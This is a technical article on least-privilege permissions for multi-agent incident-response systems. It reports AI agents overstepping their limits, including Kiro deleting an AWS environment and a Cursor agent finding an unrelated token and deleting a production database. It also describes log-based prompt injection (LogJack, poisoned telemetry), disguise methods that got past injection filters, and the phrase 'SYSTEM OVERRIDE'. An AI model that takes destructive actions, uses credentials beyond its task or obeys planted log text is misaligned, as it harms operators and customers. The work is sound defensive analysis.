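# Least-privilege permissions for sub-agents in incident-response systems

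## Incident-response agents and the permissions they hold

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live service that needs an immediate response, such as an online shop whose checkout stops taking orders. Companies keep engineers on call for incidents and now give a growing share of the work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model "repeatedly calling tools in a loop" (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). Incident-response agents search logs, compare metrics and look for a recent change that might explain the problem, and some also restart or roll back the faulty service. Many systems divide this work among several agents. Each agent's permissions in production limit how much damage it can do if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. Least privilege is the rule that each program gets only the permissions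 its task requires, and only while it requires them.

### One incident, from alert to recovery

Suppose a shop releases a new version of its checkout service that never discards the objects it caches. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to reclaim it. Requests slow down, and callers that time out retry, which adds traffic. Response times exceed the company's own limit, and an alert fires. This example adapts one in a survey of AI in service operations, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which places the memory leak in a payment service that checkout calls.

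Zhao and colleagues divide the response to an incident into six stages, which make different demands on access:

| Stage | In the checkout incident | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Response times cross the limit and an alert fires. | Read metrics |
| Triage | Slow pages, rising memory and abandoned orders turn out to be one incident, which goes to the checkout team. | Read alerts and service ownership; update the ticket |
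| Localize | Checkout looks like the source, rather than the database or the payment provider. | Read logs, metrics and records of individual requests |
| Diagnose | The new release never empties its cache, so memory fills and requests stall. | Read all of the above, plus release history and code |
| Mitigate | The team restarts checkout or returns it to the previous version. | Change the running service |
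| Learn | The team adds a memory alert and a test for the leak. | Change monitors, tests and documents |

Only mitigation needs permission to change the running service. It also involves a choice that must draw on what the earlier stages found. A restart clears the memory and improves response times for a while, but the faulty version is still running and the leak begins again. A rollback to the previous version removes the cause. A successful reply from the production system doesn't end the incident in either case. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only once response times and the queues of waiting work are acceptable again.

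Commercial agents now handle incidents from alert to fix. AWS sells Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), which became generally available on 31 March 2026. It starts an investigation from an incident ticket, groups related alarms, and checks telemetry (logs, metrics and traces) against code and deployment data to find a root cause. It then proposes a fix, specifying the operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. Microsoft demonstrated its Azure SRE Agent in February 2026 on two staged incidents, an unreachable database and a machine with runaway processes. The agent detected, diagnosed and repaired both while people only clicked to approve. Customers can also put the agent in an autonomous mode, where it acts without approval.

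The systems in published research act with less authority than the commercial products. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and recorded the most authority each one exercised in its evaluation. Fourteen only advised a person, six chose their own queries but changed nothing, and two made changes on their own within a narrow set of permitted actions. The audit covers systems with a published evaluation, so it includes neither AWS's agent nor Microsoft's, and there is little independent evidence on how well agents handle the mitigation stage in production.

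### From the model to the production API

A language model without tools can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model suggests steps and a person carries them out one at a time. A tool is a function that a model can call to perform one or more operations. An operation is a single action available through an API, such as reading a log or restarting a service. An API is the interface through which programs control a system.

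The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, is a standard way to offer tools to a model. In the specification, the host is the AI application, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a program that provides the tools. A log-storage company can therefore write one server and expect agents from many vendors to use it. In the announcement of the 28 July 2026 release, the protocol's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since that release, every request has been self-contained, so a server can handle each call without keeping data from the one before.

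Production systems do not open their APIs to everyone. A credential is the key, token or account by which a production API recognises a caller and decides what to allow. Many designs also place a gateway between the agents and the APIs, a program that checks each call and can refuse it. AWS's *Build multi-agent site reliability engineering assistants with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a tutorial on simulated data, has both. A log search in that design travels as follows:

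1. The model behind the logs agent writes out a tool call: the name of the search tool and its arguments, say "errors from checkout, last thirty minutes".
2. The ordinary software around the model turns this text into an MCP request and sends it to the gateway, together with a token that identifies the calling application.
3. The gateway checks the token and translates the request into the form that the logs API expects.
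4. The gateway adds the API key for the logs system, which it obtains from a separate credential service.
5. The logs API checks the key, runs the search and returns the matching lines. They go back along the same route into the model's context, the text from which it works out its next step.

The model never handles the API key, so it cannot leak the key. But the logs API checks only the key, so if that key also allowed deleting logs, the API would delete them for any caller whose request the gateway let through.

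The AWS tutorial lists 21 tools. One searches the list itself, and the other twenty have harmless-looking names that begin with words like "get", "search" or "analyze". These names indicate what the designer intended, but an administrator sets the credential's permissions elsewhere. Similarly, Microsoft notes that choosing "Write" when connecting its agent to Google's cloud grants no additional permission there, because Google's own access rules determine what the agent can reach.

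An agent's scope is everything it may do, defined by the permitted operations, targets, arguments and times. For example, "read logs" is a looser scope than "read the logs of checkout, at most one hour at a time, while the incident is open". Each limit in the tighter scope needs a component that can check it. Approval is a further condition. In Microsoft's agent, run modes determine whether the agent must ask before acting, and permissions determine whether it can reach the resource at all, so an action goes ahead only if both allow it.

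### Why teams use several agents

PagerDuty (2026), which sells on-call and alerting software, described why its first incident agent stopped working. That version was a single agent with a large context and a set of tools. As engineers gave it more alerts, past incidents and runbooks (written procedures for known problems), its decisions got worse, an effect researchers call context rot. Each new tool also added instructions that competed with the old ones for the model's attention. The agent tested hypotheses one at a time, so a moderately complex incident with three or four candidate causes could take more than ten minutes.

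PagerDuty split the work between a coordinator and sub-agents. The coordinator takes the alert, assigns subtasks and combines the findings. A sub-agent is an agent that the coordinator starts for one kind of subtask, with its own instructions and context. The coordinator proposes several possible causes, such as a name-resolution failure, a bad release or a slow dependency, and starts one sub-agent to investigate each. The sub-agents work in parallel, and each reports evidence for or against its hypothesis.

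These reasons concern quality and speed, and they may weaken with time. PagerDuty notes that newer models cope better with long contexts, though cost and delay remain. Zhao and colleagues doubt that adding agents helps in itself, citing pipelines without agents that match or beat more elaborate designs at lower cost. They think using several agents makes sense when the agents differ in their data, tools, permissions or responsibility for checking. The argument from permissions would still apply even if one model could fit the whole incident in its context.

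Dividing work among sub-agents does not by itself limit their permissions. PagerDuty divides the work by hypothesis, and a sub-agent testing whether a bad release caused the incident needs logs and metrics as much as one testing whether a slow dependency did. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), since 27 July 2026 a customer's custom agent that approaches its context limit hands work to a sub-agent with access to the same tools and skills. This helps with long sessions but does not reduce permissions.

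Division by data source is more promising, since an agent that only reads logs does not need permission to restart anything. Even then, each agent needs its own credential. If the log-reading agent and the repairing agent share a key, the production API cannot tell them apart and gives both the same permissions. The production API or a gateway in front of it can check the credential, as long as whichever checks it can refuse the call. PagerDuty's sub-agents have individual task identifiers, but these are for routing results, tracing failures and cancelling work, and are not credentials that a production API could use to refuse a call.

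### Least privilege, and two ways to get round it

Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege in 1975 as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the argument holds even without an attacker. They also noted that when a privilege is misused, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

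Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded in 1975 that a system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is also a reason to give agents separate credentials. They call an entity that can hold permissions a principal and describe it as the unit of accountability. Five agents that share one key are a single principal to the production API.

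Least privilege is hard to apply to general AI agents. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app, whose developer knows its purpose and can choose its permissions in advance. A general agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change with the next message, so the right permissions can change too. Incident response is an easier case than most because a log-reading agent's job hardly varies between incidents. A repairing agent's permissions are harder to set in advance, since what it should repair depends on a diagnosis that nobody has when the incident starts.

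Prompt injection is text planted in data that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It can lead the agent to misuse a permission it holds. A customer of the shop could type such text into an address field, and if checkout logs the address, the log-reading agent will read it.

A confused deputy is a program that can be made to use its legitimate authority for a party that lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that had permission to write files in its own directory. A user destroyed the company's billing records by naming the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output.

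Text planted in a log may lead the log-reading agent to report that the checkout service needs a restart. The repairing agent, which is permitted to restart checkout, may then act on that report. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to an unclear boundary between code and data, because the text an agent reads also drives its reasoning.

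### The checkout service and its five agents

The shop runs checkout on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A pod is one running copy of a program. A deployment records which version of the program should run and in how many copies, and Kubernetes starts and replaces pods until the cluster matches that record. Restarting checkout means replacing its pods, and rolling it back means putting the earlier version into the deployment. A namespace is a named section of the cluster, and all of checkout is in the namespace "shop". A role lists the permitted operations on particular kinds of object within one namespace, such as reading pods and their logs in "shop". It takes effect when an administrator binds it to an identity, such as the account that an agent uses.

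Five agents respond to the shop's incidents:

- The coordinator takes the alert, hands out subtasks and combines the findings.
- The log reader searches checkout's logs for errors.
- The metrics reader compares memory, traffic and response times before and after the trouble began.
- The change-history reader lists recent releases and configuration changes.
- The remediation agent restarts checkout or rolls it back, and it is the only one whose job includes changing production.

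In the leaking-cache incident, the three readers work in parallel. The log reader finds that pods are running out of memory, the metrics reader finds the minute when memory use began to climb, and the change-history reader finds a release just before it. The coordinator combines these findings and requests a rollback from the remediation agent. Research systems have used the same division. STRATUS, one of the two systems in the survey by Zhao and colleagues that made changes on their own, separates read-only agents from a repair agent that can undo its own changes.

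The log reader is not supposed to restart checkout, but a planted line in the logs could tell it to. Its instructions probably tell it only to read logs, and its tool list may contain only tools for that. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a rule that depends on the model's behaviour holds only with some probability, and that a guard that refuses 99% of improper requests still lets the remaining 1% through. A short tool list is better, but it offers little protection if one of the tools can run arbitrary commands with a powerful credential. Kubernetes can refuse the restart itself if the log reader has its own account with a read-only role. AWS gives its agent this kind of access, which customers can limit to chosen namespaces. Sharing an account that can restart services would remove this protection, even if the log reader's instructions stayed the same.

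## What happens when an agent can do more than its job needs

If the shop's log reader shares an account that can restart checkout, the extra permission does no harm until the model behind the log reader calls the restart. The model may misjudge the situation and choose a harmful operation on its own, or it may follow instructions that an outsider planted in the data it reads.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps against both its own mistakes and text planted by an attacker. Better models and clearer instructions should make mistakes rarer, but an attacker can reword planted text until it works. Outsiders know about mistakes mostly from accounts of real outages, written by people and companies with reputations to protect, while the evidence on planted text comes mostly from controlled tests.

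### The AWS outage of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

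Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and user error in a published reply. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon adds that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand.

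That is a fair point, since a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But it leaves little difference between the two accounts. In both, Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, which were too broad.

Neither account describes the engineer's task, so it is unclear which permissions Kiro needed. If the job was to change part of the environment, a role without permission to delete would have blocked the deletion, though not a bad change that the role allowed. If the job involved replacing resources, the role needed permission to delete, and only a second person's review could have stopped the deletion. Amazon refers to "numerous safeguards" but names only one technical safeguard, mandatory peer review for production access, and does not say whether it also narrowed the role.

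How often this happens inside Amazon is in dispute, and outsiders can't settle it. Employees told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", though The Decoder also reports the company saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The December outage is weak evidence about how often agents err, but fairly good evidence about the role of permissions, since Amazon has the most reason to play the event down and still confirms that the permissions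 were too broad.

### The deleted database

In spring 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reproduces much of the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted online. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (the virtual disk that holds a database's files) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an API token that it found in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took one API call and, by Crane's count, nine seconds.

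Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning that the same token could also delete production volumes. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the rehearsal copy of the system. A model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what led to the call. The agent also quoted a standing rule against running destructive version-control commands unless the user asked for them, so its instructions did address irreversible actions, but not the deletion of volumes.

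Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A Railway account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, with the option of limiting it to a single environment such as staging. Third-party applications have a separate route, in which the user grants each permission individually. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

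The agent's task did not require deleting production data, so a token limited to staging should have been enough, and Railway's API would then have rejected a request to delete a production volume. The token's intended job, managing domains, is harder to restrict this way. Domains belong to the live service, so the token would probably need access to production. As Abdelwahab describes the levels, the first three limit which projects and environments a token can reach, but not which operations it can perform. A project token for production could therefore still have deleted the database. Preventing that requires a limit on operations that allows domain changes but blocks volume deletion.

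*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) analyses what appears to be the same event, using a discussion thread about an agent that wiped a Railway database in nine seconds. Jarmak traces the problem to one identity that could reach both the live data and the backups. Blast radius is how much of the system one action can affect if it goes wrong. A database and its backups share a blast radius if one credential can delete both, even if architecture diagrams show them as separate.

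Jarmak reports that the backups could not be recovered, but Railway did recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the API deleted the volume's backups along with the volume, so they appeared to be gone in the customer's dashboard. Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The correction supports Jarmak's argument, because a customer's token should never be able to touch those offsite copies.

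Railway (2026) announced afterwards, on 1 May, that volumes deleted through its API are now held for 48 hours. The dashboard had always done this, but the API had removed volumes at once. A token can still delete as much as before, but the customer has two days to notice.

The agent in this case was never given the token. It searched for one and found it in a file on the machine. For this reason, Jarmak measures blast radius by everything the running process can reach, including files, network routes, stored tokens and any service that will act on its behalf. The shop's log reader could have a read-only Kubernetes account and still be able to delete checkout if an engineer's cluster key sits in a folder that the log reader's shell can open. Listing the permissions of the agent's assigned account would miss this.

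Newer models still make such mistakes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes Claude Opus 5 destroying a database after confusing the production environment with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

These cases involved single coding agents, usually working for one engineer with that engineer's access, rather than multi-agent systems built for incident response. They show what excess permission makes possible, but not how often an incident-response agent would make the same errors. As in incident response, however, the agent was trying to fix something that was broken. One Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which is also what a remediation agent does in autonomous mode.

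Outage reports also omit mistakes that nobody noticed. Jarmak cites a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that placed risks in 328 workspace tasks. In about two thirds of 6,560 runs, the agent finished the task but also did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. The tasks were designed to go wrong, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, but it does show that finishing a task is weak evidence that an agent stayed within its job.

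Giving an agent too little access can cause problems too. Jarmak also summarises one organisation's account of a year of internal agent deployments, in which agents with too little access reasoned from partial information and agents with too much turned small mistakes into large ones. Because the first problem comes from being able to read too little and the second from being able to write too much, Jarmak recommends setting read and write access separately. In the shop, the metrics reader could see the metrics of every service that checkout depends on but not change them.

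### False evidence in telemetry

A customer can get text into the shop's logs, for example through the address field, without having an account on the shop's cloud or knowing which agents read the logs. Input that causes an error is especially likely to end up there, because programs usually log the input along with the error.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first security analysis of AI agents for IT operations. The attack plants false telemetry that offers a plausible but wrong explanation of an error, along with a fix. The agent adopts the fix because it appears to solve the problem the agent is working on. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, and got past three programs built to detect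 prompt injection.

The harmful fix can look routine. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) gives the example of an agent that downgrades an installed package to a version with a known vulnerability. The shop's remediation agent is allowed to do something very similar, because a rollback replaces the current version of checkout with an older one. If planted log lines blame the new release and recommend an earlier version that attackers know how to break into, rolling back to that version is still part of the agent's job. Restricting the agent to checkout in the "shop" namespace would keep the damage from reaching other services. Preventing the rollback would require a limit on the arguments, such as a list of versions that the agent may restore.

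Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence that cleans telemetry before the model reads it. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure, since the company's own software writes most of it, and on most diagnoses depending little on users' text. In their tests it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its normal work. This is encouraging, although they also chose the attacks. Cleaning probably works least well when the user's text is the evidence. If an unusual character in an address crashes checkout, a log reader that receives only a placeholder will have trouble finding the cause.

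*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, recommends checking signals against each other, since a manipulated signal usually arrives through a single channel. Several agents with different data sources are well suited to this. An attacker who can write a log line claiming that the new release broke checkout can't easily make memory use climb at the minute of the release. If the coordinator checks the claim with the metrics reader and the change-history reader before it requests a rollback, the planted line has to agree with data that the attacker doesn't control. In the leaking-cache incident, though, the new release really is at fault, and an attacker could use that true finding to push for a rollback to the wrong earlier version.

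The same survey notes that much of the evidence in this area comes from general tool-using agents, and that the attack by Pasquini and colleagues is the direct test on operations agents. It adds that an attack can do harm by delaying the right fix, for example by making an agent refuse repeatedly or assign the incident to the wrong team. Narrow permissions don't prevent this, because the harm comes from the agent's failure to act.

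### LogJack

The most detailed test of planted text in logs is *LogJack*, an April 2026 benchmark by Harsh Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently. Shah (2026) placed 42 texts in real AWS resources such as application logs, error reports and automated build output. Thirty-two were hostile. Six of those were designed to run the attacker's code on the agent's machine, and the rest to raise an account's privileges, copy data out, change configuration or create new resources. The other ten were harmless and contained realistic errors, some with a record of completed repairs.

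The hostile texts varied in how obvious they were. Some contained phrases such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others read like ordinary operational notes, with an error message followed by a recommended repair and the number of an invented runbook. A third group split the command over several lines or hid it inside structured data.

Each model worked as a debugging agent with three tools for reading and two for running commands, one for the AWS command line and one for the shell. The command tools accepted any command. They recorded and classified what the model asked for and executed nothing. Shah tested eight models from seven providers under three sets of instructions:

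- Under "active" instructions, the model could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- Under "passive" instructions, the same text ended by telling the model to report its findings and "not execute any fixes".
- Under "encouraged" instructions, the model had to use its tools and carry out any fix it identified.

Each model received each hostile text five times under each set of instructions, for 160 trials per model and condition. Shah mainly measures how often the first dangerous command copied the planted one word for word. A second measure counts any dangerous command, copied or not. The table gives both measures under active instructions, the copying rate under passive instructions, and how often a model ran a dangerous command after reading a harmless text.

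| Model | Copied the planted command (active) | Any dangerous command (active) | Copied the planted command (passive) | Dangerous command on harmless logs (active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
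| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Disguising hostile text made a large difference. GPT-4o ignored one openly hostile text in all five trials but obeyed a disguised one, which cited a made-up procedure number, in all five. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying that the logs documented the solution. This is a problem for incident response, where a good agent is supposed to find the documented fix and apply it. A log line that looks like a runbook step has no more authority than any other line, but an agent can't tell that from its wording.

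Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never copied a planted command, yet it ran some other dangerous command in 31 trials. It ran none on the harmless texts, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands no more often on hostile texts (15.6%) than on harmless ones (18%). The simplest explanation is that it ran risky commands while debugging whether or not anyone was attacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro once spotted a suspicious text, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and then carried out the rest, which changed a production setting.

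Llama also ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with harmless texts. An agent that makes such mistakes while holding an administrator's credential could do damage without any attacker.

The six texts that aimed to run the attacker's code succeeded at least once on six of the eight models. Under active instructions, Llama and Gemini each requested the code in 29 of 30 trials and GPT-4o in 22. Neither Claude model requested it under any instructions. Ordering the models to carry out fixes raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19.

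Telling models not to execute fixes reduced copying to below 2% for every model except Llama, which remained at 30%. No model ran a dangerous command on the harmless texts. The instruction doesn't interfere with the work of the shop's three readers, since running fixes was never their job. But models can fail to follow it, as Llama's result shows. The remediation agent can't be given the instruction because its job is to execute fixes.

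Shah also ran the texts through commercial filters meant to catch prompt injection, and they caught almost none of the hostile ones. Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32, an obvious one. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless text. The AWS filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the planted text. The other three detected the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Time stamps, severity levels and service names apparently made the text look routine to classifiers trained on blunter attacks. When Shah reported the problem to Google, the company replied that bypasses of this kind fall outside its reward programme.

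Checking the model's proposed commands worked somewhat better than checking the text it reads, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns. Shah does not consider checking commands sufficient and recommends combining it with human approval for changes and with tools that can do no more than the job requires.

Several features of the test raise the rates or make them uncertain. The two command tools were free-form, and Shah describes the results as an upper bound for agents with more constrained tools. The study measures only the commands models requested, since nobody ran them, and in a real system some would have failed for lack of permission. Commands counted as dangerous if they matched simple text patterns, which nobody validated. Shah wrote the hostile texts and graded their difficulty. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 160 trials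 as independent when they come from 32 texts repeated five times each. Several of the models have had successors since Shah ran the evaluations on 9 and 10 April 2026, and there seems to be no published repeat of LogJack on newer ones. Rates differed widely between models in the test, so they may not apply to a model it didn't include.

The log reader's read-only role in Kubernetes stops it from changing checkout, and other production systems would also reject its requests if it has no credentials for them. But no Kubernetes role can stop a shell command that runs on the agent's own machine, because the command never reaches a production API. Once an attacker's code is running there, it can search for stored credentials, as the Cursor agent did, so the shop has to remove the shell tool. Shah argues that a debugging agent with neither a shell nor write access can't raise privileges or run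 an attacker's code, whatever it reads.

Read access is also risky because, as Jarmak points out, whatever an identity can read may leak through the model's output. A shop's logs may contain names, addresses and order details, and an agent that reads them and can post to an outside chat service could send those details there.

An agent also can't rely on labels inside the text to tell which lines are trustworthy, because the attacker can write the labels too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test of a simple check on where information came from. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have the software around the model record which tool call had returned each piece of text. The label "this came from checkout's logs" then comes from the log search, so a customer can't forge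 it by typing it into a form.

### How common excess permissions are

The best recent figures come from a company with a product to sell. 1Password, which makes password and credential software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports the results:

- 71% of respondents said that their agents can reach sensitive information.
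- At about four in ten organisations, agents reach data beyond what anyone approved.
- 40% of developers give agents persistent access to systems and secrets, which remains after the task ends.
- 47% of developers have had an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output.
- 33% of developers who use agents said that their company had suffered a breach or security incident involving overprivileged non-human identities.

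1Password is building a tool that ties each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it, so it benefits if these numbers look alarming. The numbers are also self-reported, and staff may not notice every time an agent goes beyond its approval, so the true figure could be higher. The 33% needs the most care, because "non-human identities" normally include the accounts of ordinary scripts and services as well as those of AI agents. The 47% covers agents of all kinds, with no separate figure for incident response, and some of the unintended actions may have been trivial.

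The survey loosely suggests that PocketOS's token was not unusual. About a quarter of the developers write credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, where an agent looking for a way around an obstacle will find them. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, attributes this to convenience and argues that the secure option has to become the easy one. Abdelwahab makes a similar argument about Railway's tokens.

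One respondent described an agent that had been using an expired credential. Nobody knew until a major system went down, and finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

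## Listing the operations and what each one can really do

Before deciding what each of the shop's five agents may do, someone has to list the operations that incident work involves and find out which permission each operation needs. The names of operations and permissions are a poor guide to what they allow. Crane created PocketOS's token to manage domains, but the token could also delete a database. In Kubernetes, the permission to restart checkout also allows an agent to replace the program that checkout runs, and a permission that many monitoring tools hold for reading metrics also allows them to run commands.

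### Twelve operations and their effects

Twelve operations cover most of the work in the checkout incident. They fall into five classes by effect:

- A read returns information and leaves the service as it was.
- A reversible change is one that an operator can undo by restoring the earlier setting.
- A change needing compensation has consequences that remain after the setting is restored, so someone has to repair them separately, for example by refunding a customer whom the shop charged twice.
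- An irreversible change destroys something that nobody can restore.
- A change to permissions alters what some account can do from then on.

| Operation | Permission it takes | Effect in ordinary use | What else the permission allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Read pod logs | Read | Seeing customer data that checkout logged |
| List pods | List pods | Read | Seeing passwords written into a pod's settings |
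| Query metrics | Usually set in the monitoring system | Read | Slowing that system with heavy queries |
| Read deployment history | Read the records of old versions | Read | Seeing the settings of those versions |
| Read configuration | Read configuration objects | Read | Seeing credentials that someone stored there by mistake |
| Read secrets | Read secrets | Read | Acting as other accounts in the namespace |
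| Run a command in a container | Execute in pods | Depends on the command, irreversible at worst | Anything checkout itself can do |
| Restart | Patch the deployment | Needs compensation | Running a different program as checkout |
| Scale | Change the deployment's scale | Reversible | Stopping checkout by asking for zero pods |
| Roll back | Patch the deployment | Reversible, if the release changed no data | Running a different program as checkout |
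| Delete a pod | Delete pods | Needs compensation | Deleting other services' pods in the namespace |
| Change access rules | Edit roles and their bindings | Changes permissions | Giving the agent's own permissions to other accounts |

For checkout, deleting a pod is a smaller change than a restart, though it sounds harsher. Kubernetes automatically replaces the deleted pod, whereas a restart replaces all of them. Both can interrupt a customer who is paying, so both need compensation. Both also erase the memory of the pods they replace, which in the leaking-cache incident holds the best evidence of what filled the cache. Zhao and colleagues point out that operational actions change the evidence available for later decisions. The shop should copy whatever it needs from a pod before the remediation agent replaces it.

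A rollback is only partly reversible. Kubernetes stores old versions in ReplicaSets, objects that each keep the right number of pods running for one version of a program. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, a deployment keeps ten old ReplicaSets by default, so the agent can't roll back to anything older. A rollback also restores only the pod template, the part of the deployment that describes its pods. If the new release changed the database, the older program has to work with the newer data, and someone may have to repair records by hand. Scaling doesn't create a new version in the history, so a rollback won't undo it, and whoever scales checkout has to write down the previous number of pods.

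The effect of running a command depends on the command. Inside checkout's container (the isolated environment where its program runs), a command can use whatever checkout can use, including its database password. A Kubernetes role can allow or refuse commands but can't specify which ones, so this operation belongs with the irreversible changes even when the intended command is harmless. The LogJack attacks relied on this kind of free-form command tool.

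### How platforms grade access

Platforms have their own gradings, which are a useful starting point but don't separate the same things. AWS assigns every action to one of five levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use these levels and the repository roles of GitHub, the code-hosting service, as examples of gradings that could put a price on an agent's authority. Kubernetes has no levels for single actions, but it supplies ready-made roles. The three line up roughly as follows:

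| What the caller can do | AWS levels | GitHub roles | Kubernetes roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| See things | List, Read | Read | view |
| Change things | Tagging, Write | Triage, Write, Maintain | edit |
| Change who may do what | Permissions management | Admin | admin, cluster-admin |

None of the three gradings separates reversible changes from irreversible ones. Restarting a server and deleting it are both writes, so an agent with general write access is allowed to do both. The organization has to make that distinction itself for each operation.

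"List" also means different things on different platforms. On AWS, the List access level shows which resources exist but not their contents. In Kubernetes, listing objects returns their contents too. An administrator used to AWS might let the log reader list Kubernetes secrets, expecting it to see only their names, and so give it every password in the namespace.

AWS gives tagging its own access level, which makes sense because labels often decide which rules apply to an object. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a caller who can edit a namespace's labels may be able to switch it to a weaker security policy or open network access that the administrators meant to block.

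The gradings also rank operations by power rather than confidentiality, so reading a public web address and reading customers' home addresses both count as reads. Parkinson and colleagues separately record whether an operation exposes sensitive data, and the shop's inventory should have a column for this too.

### What Kubernetes permissions can and cannot distinguish

The rules in a Kubernetes role pair kinds of object with verbs such as get, list, create, patch or delete. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC is role-based access control), reading a pod's logs takes a separate permission from reading the pod, so the metrics reader can list pods without seeing their logs. A rule can also be limited to particular objects, so the remediation agent's permission can cover only the deployment called "checkout".

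Kubernetes has no separate operation for restarting a deployment, so a restart is an edit to the deployment's pod template. The standard restart command writes the current time into a note in the template, as Kubernetes' *Well-Known Labels, Annotations and Taints* describes. The same template specifies which version of the program to run (the image), its settings and the account it runs under. Kubernetes' *Deployments* states that a change to the template, and no other change to the deployment, starts a rollout, the gradual replacement of old pods with new ones. The new time changes the template, so Kubernetes replaces the pods.

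To write that note, the remediation agent needs permission to patch the deployment. A role can't restrict which part of the deployment the agent patches, so an agent that can restart checkout can also change its image.

Kubernetes runs the role check before it decodes the contents of a request. Käldström (2025) explains in *KEP-5681*, a proposal for changing Kubernetes, that the check therefore has access to the verb, the kind of object, its namespace and its name, but not the contents of the change. Decoding every request first would let unauthorised callers use up the server's memory and processor time. Other components may also alter the contents before Kubernetes stores them.

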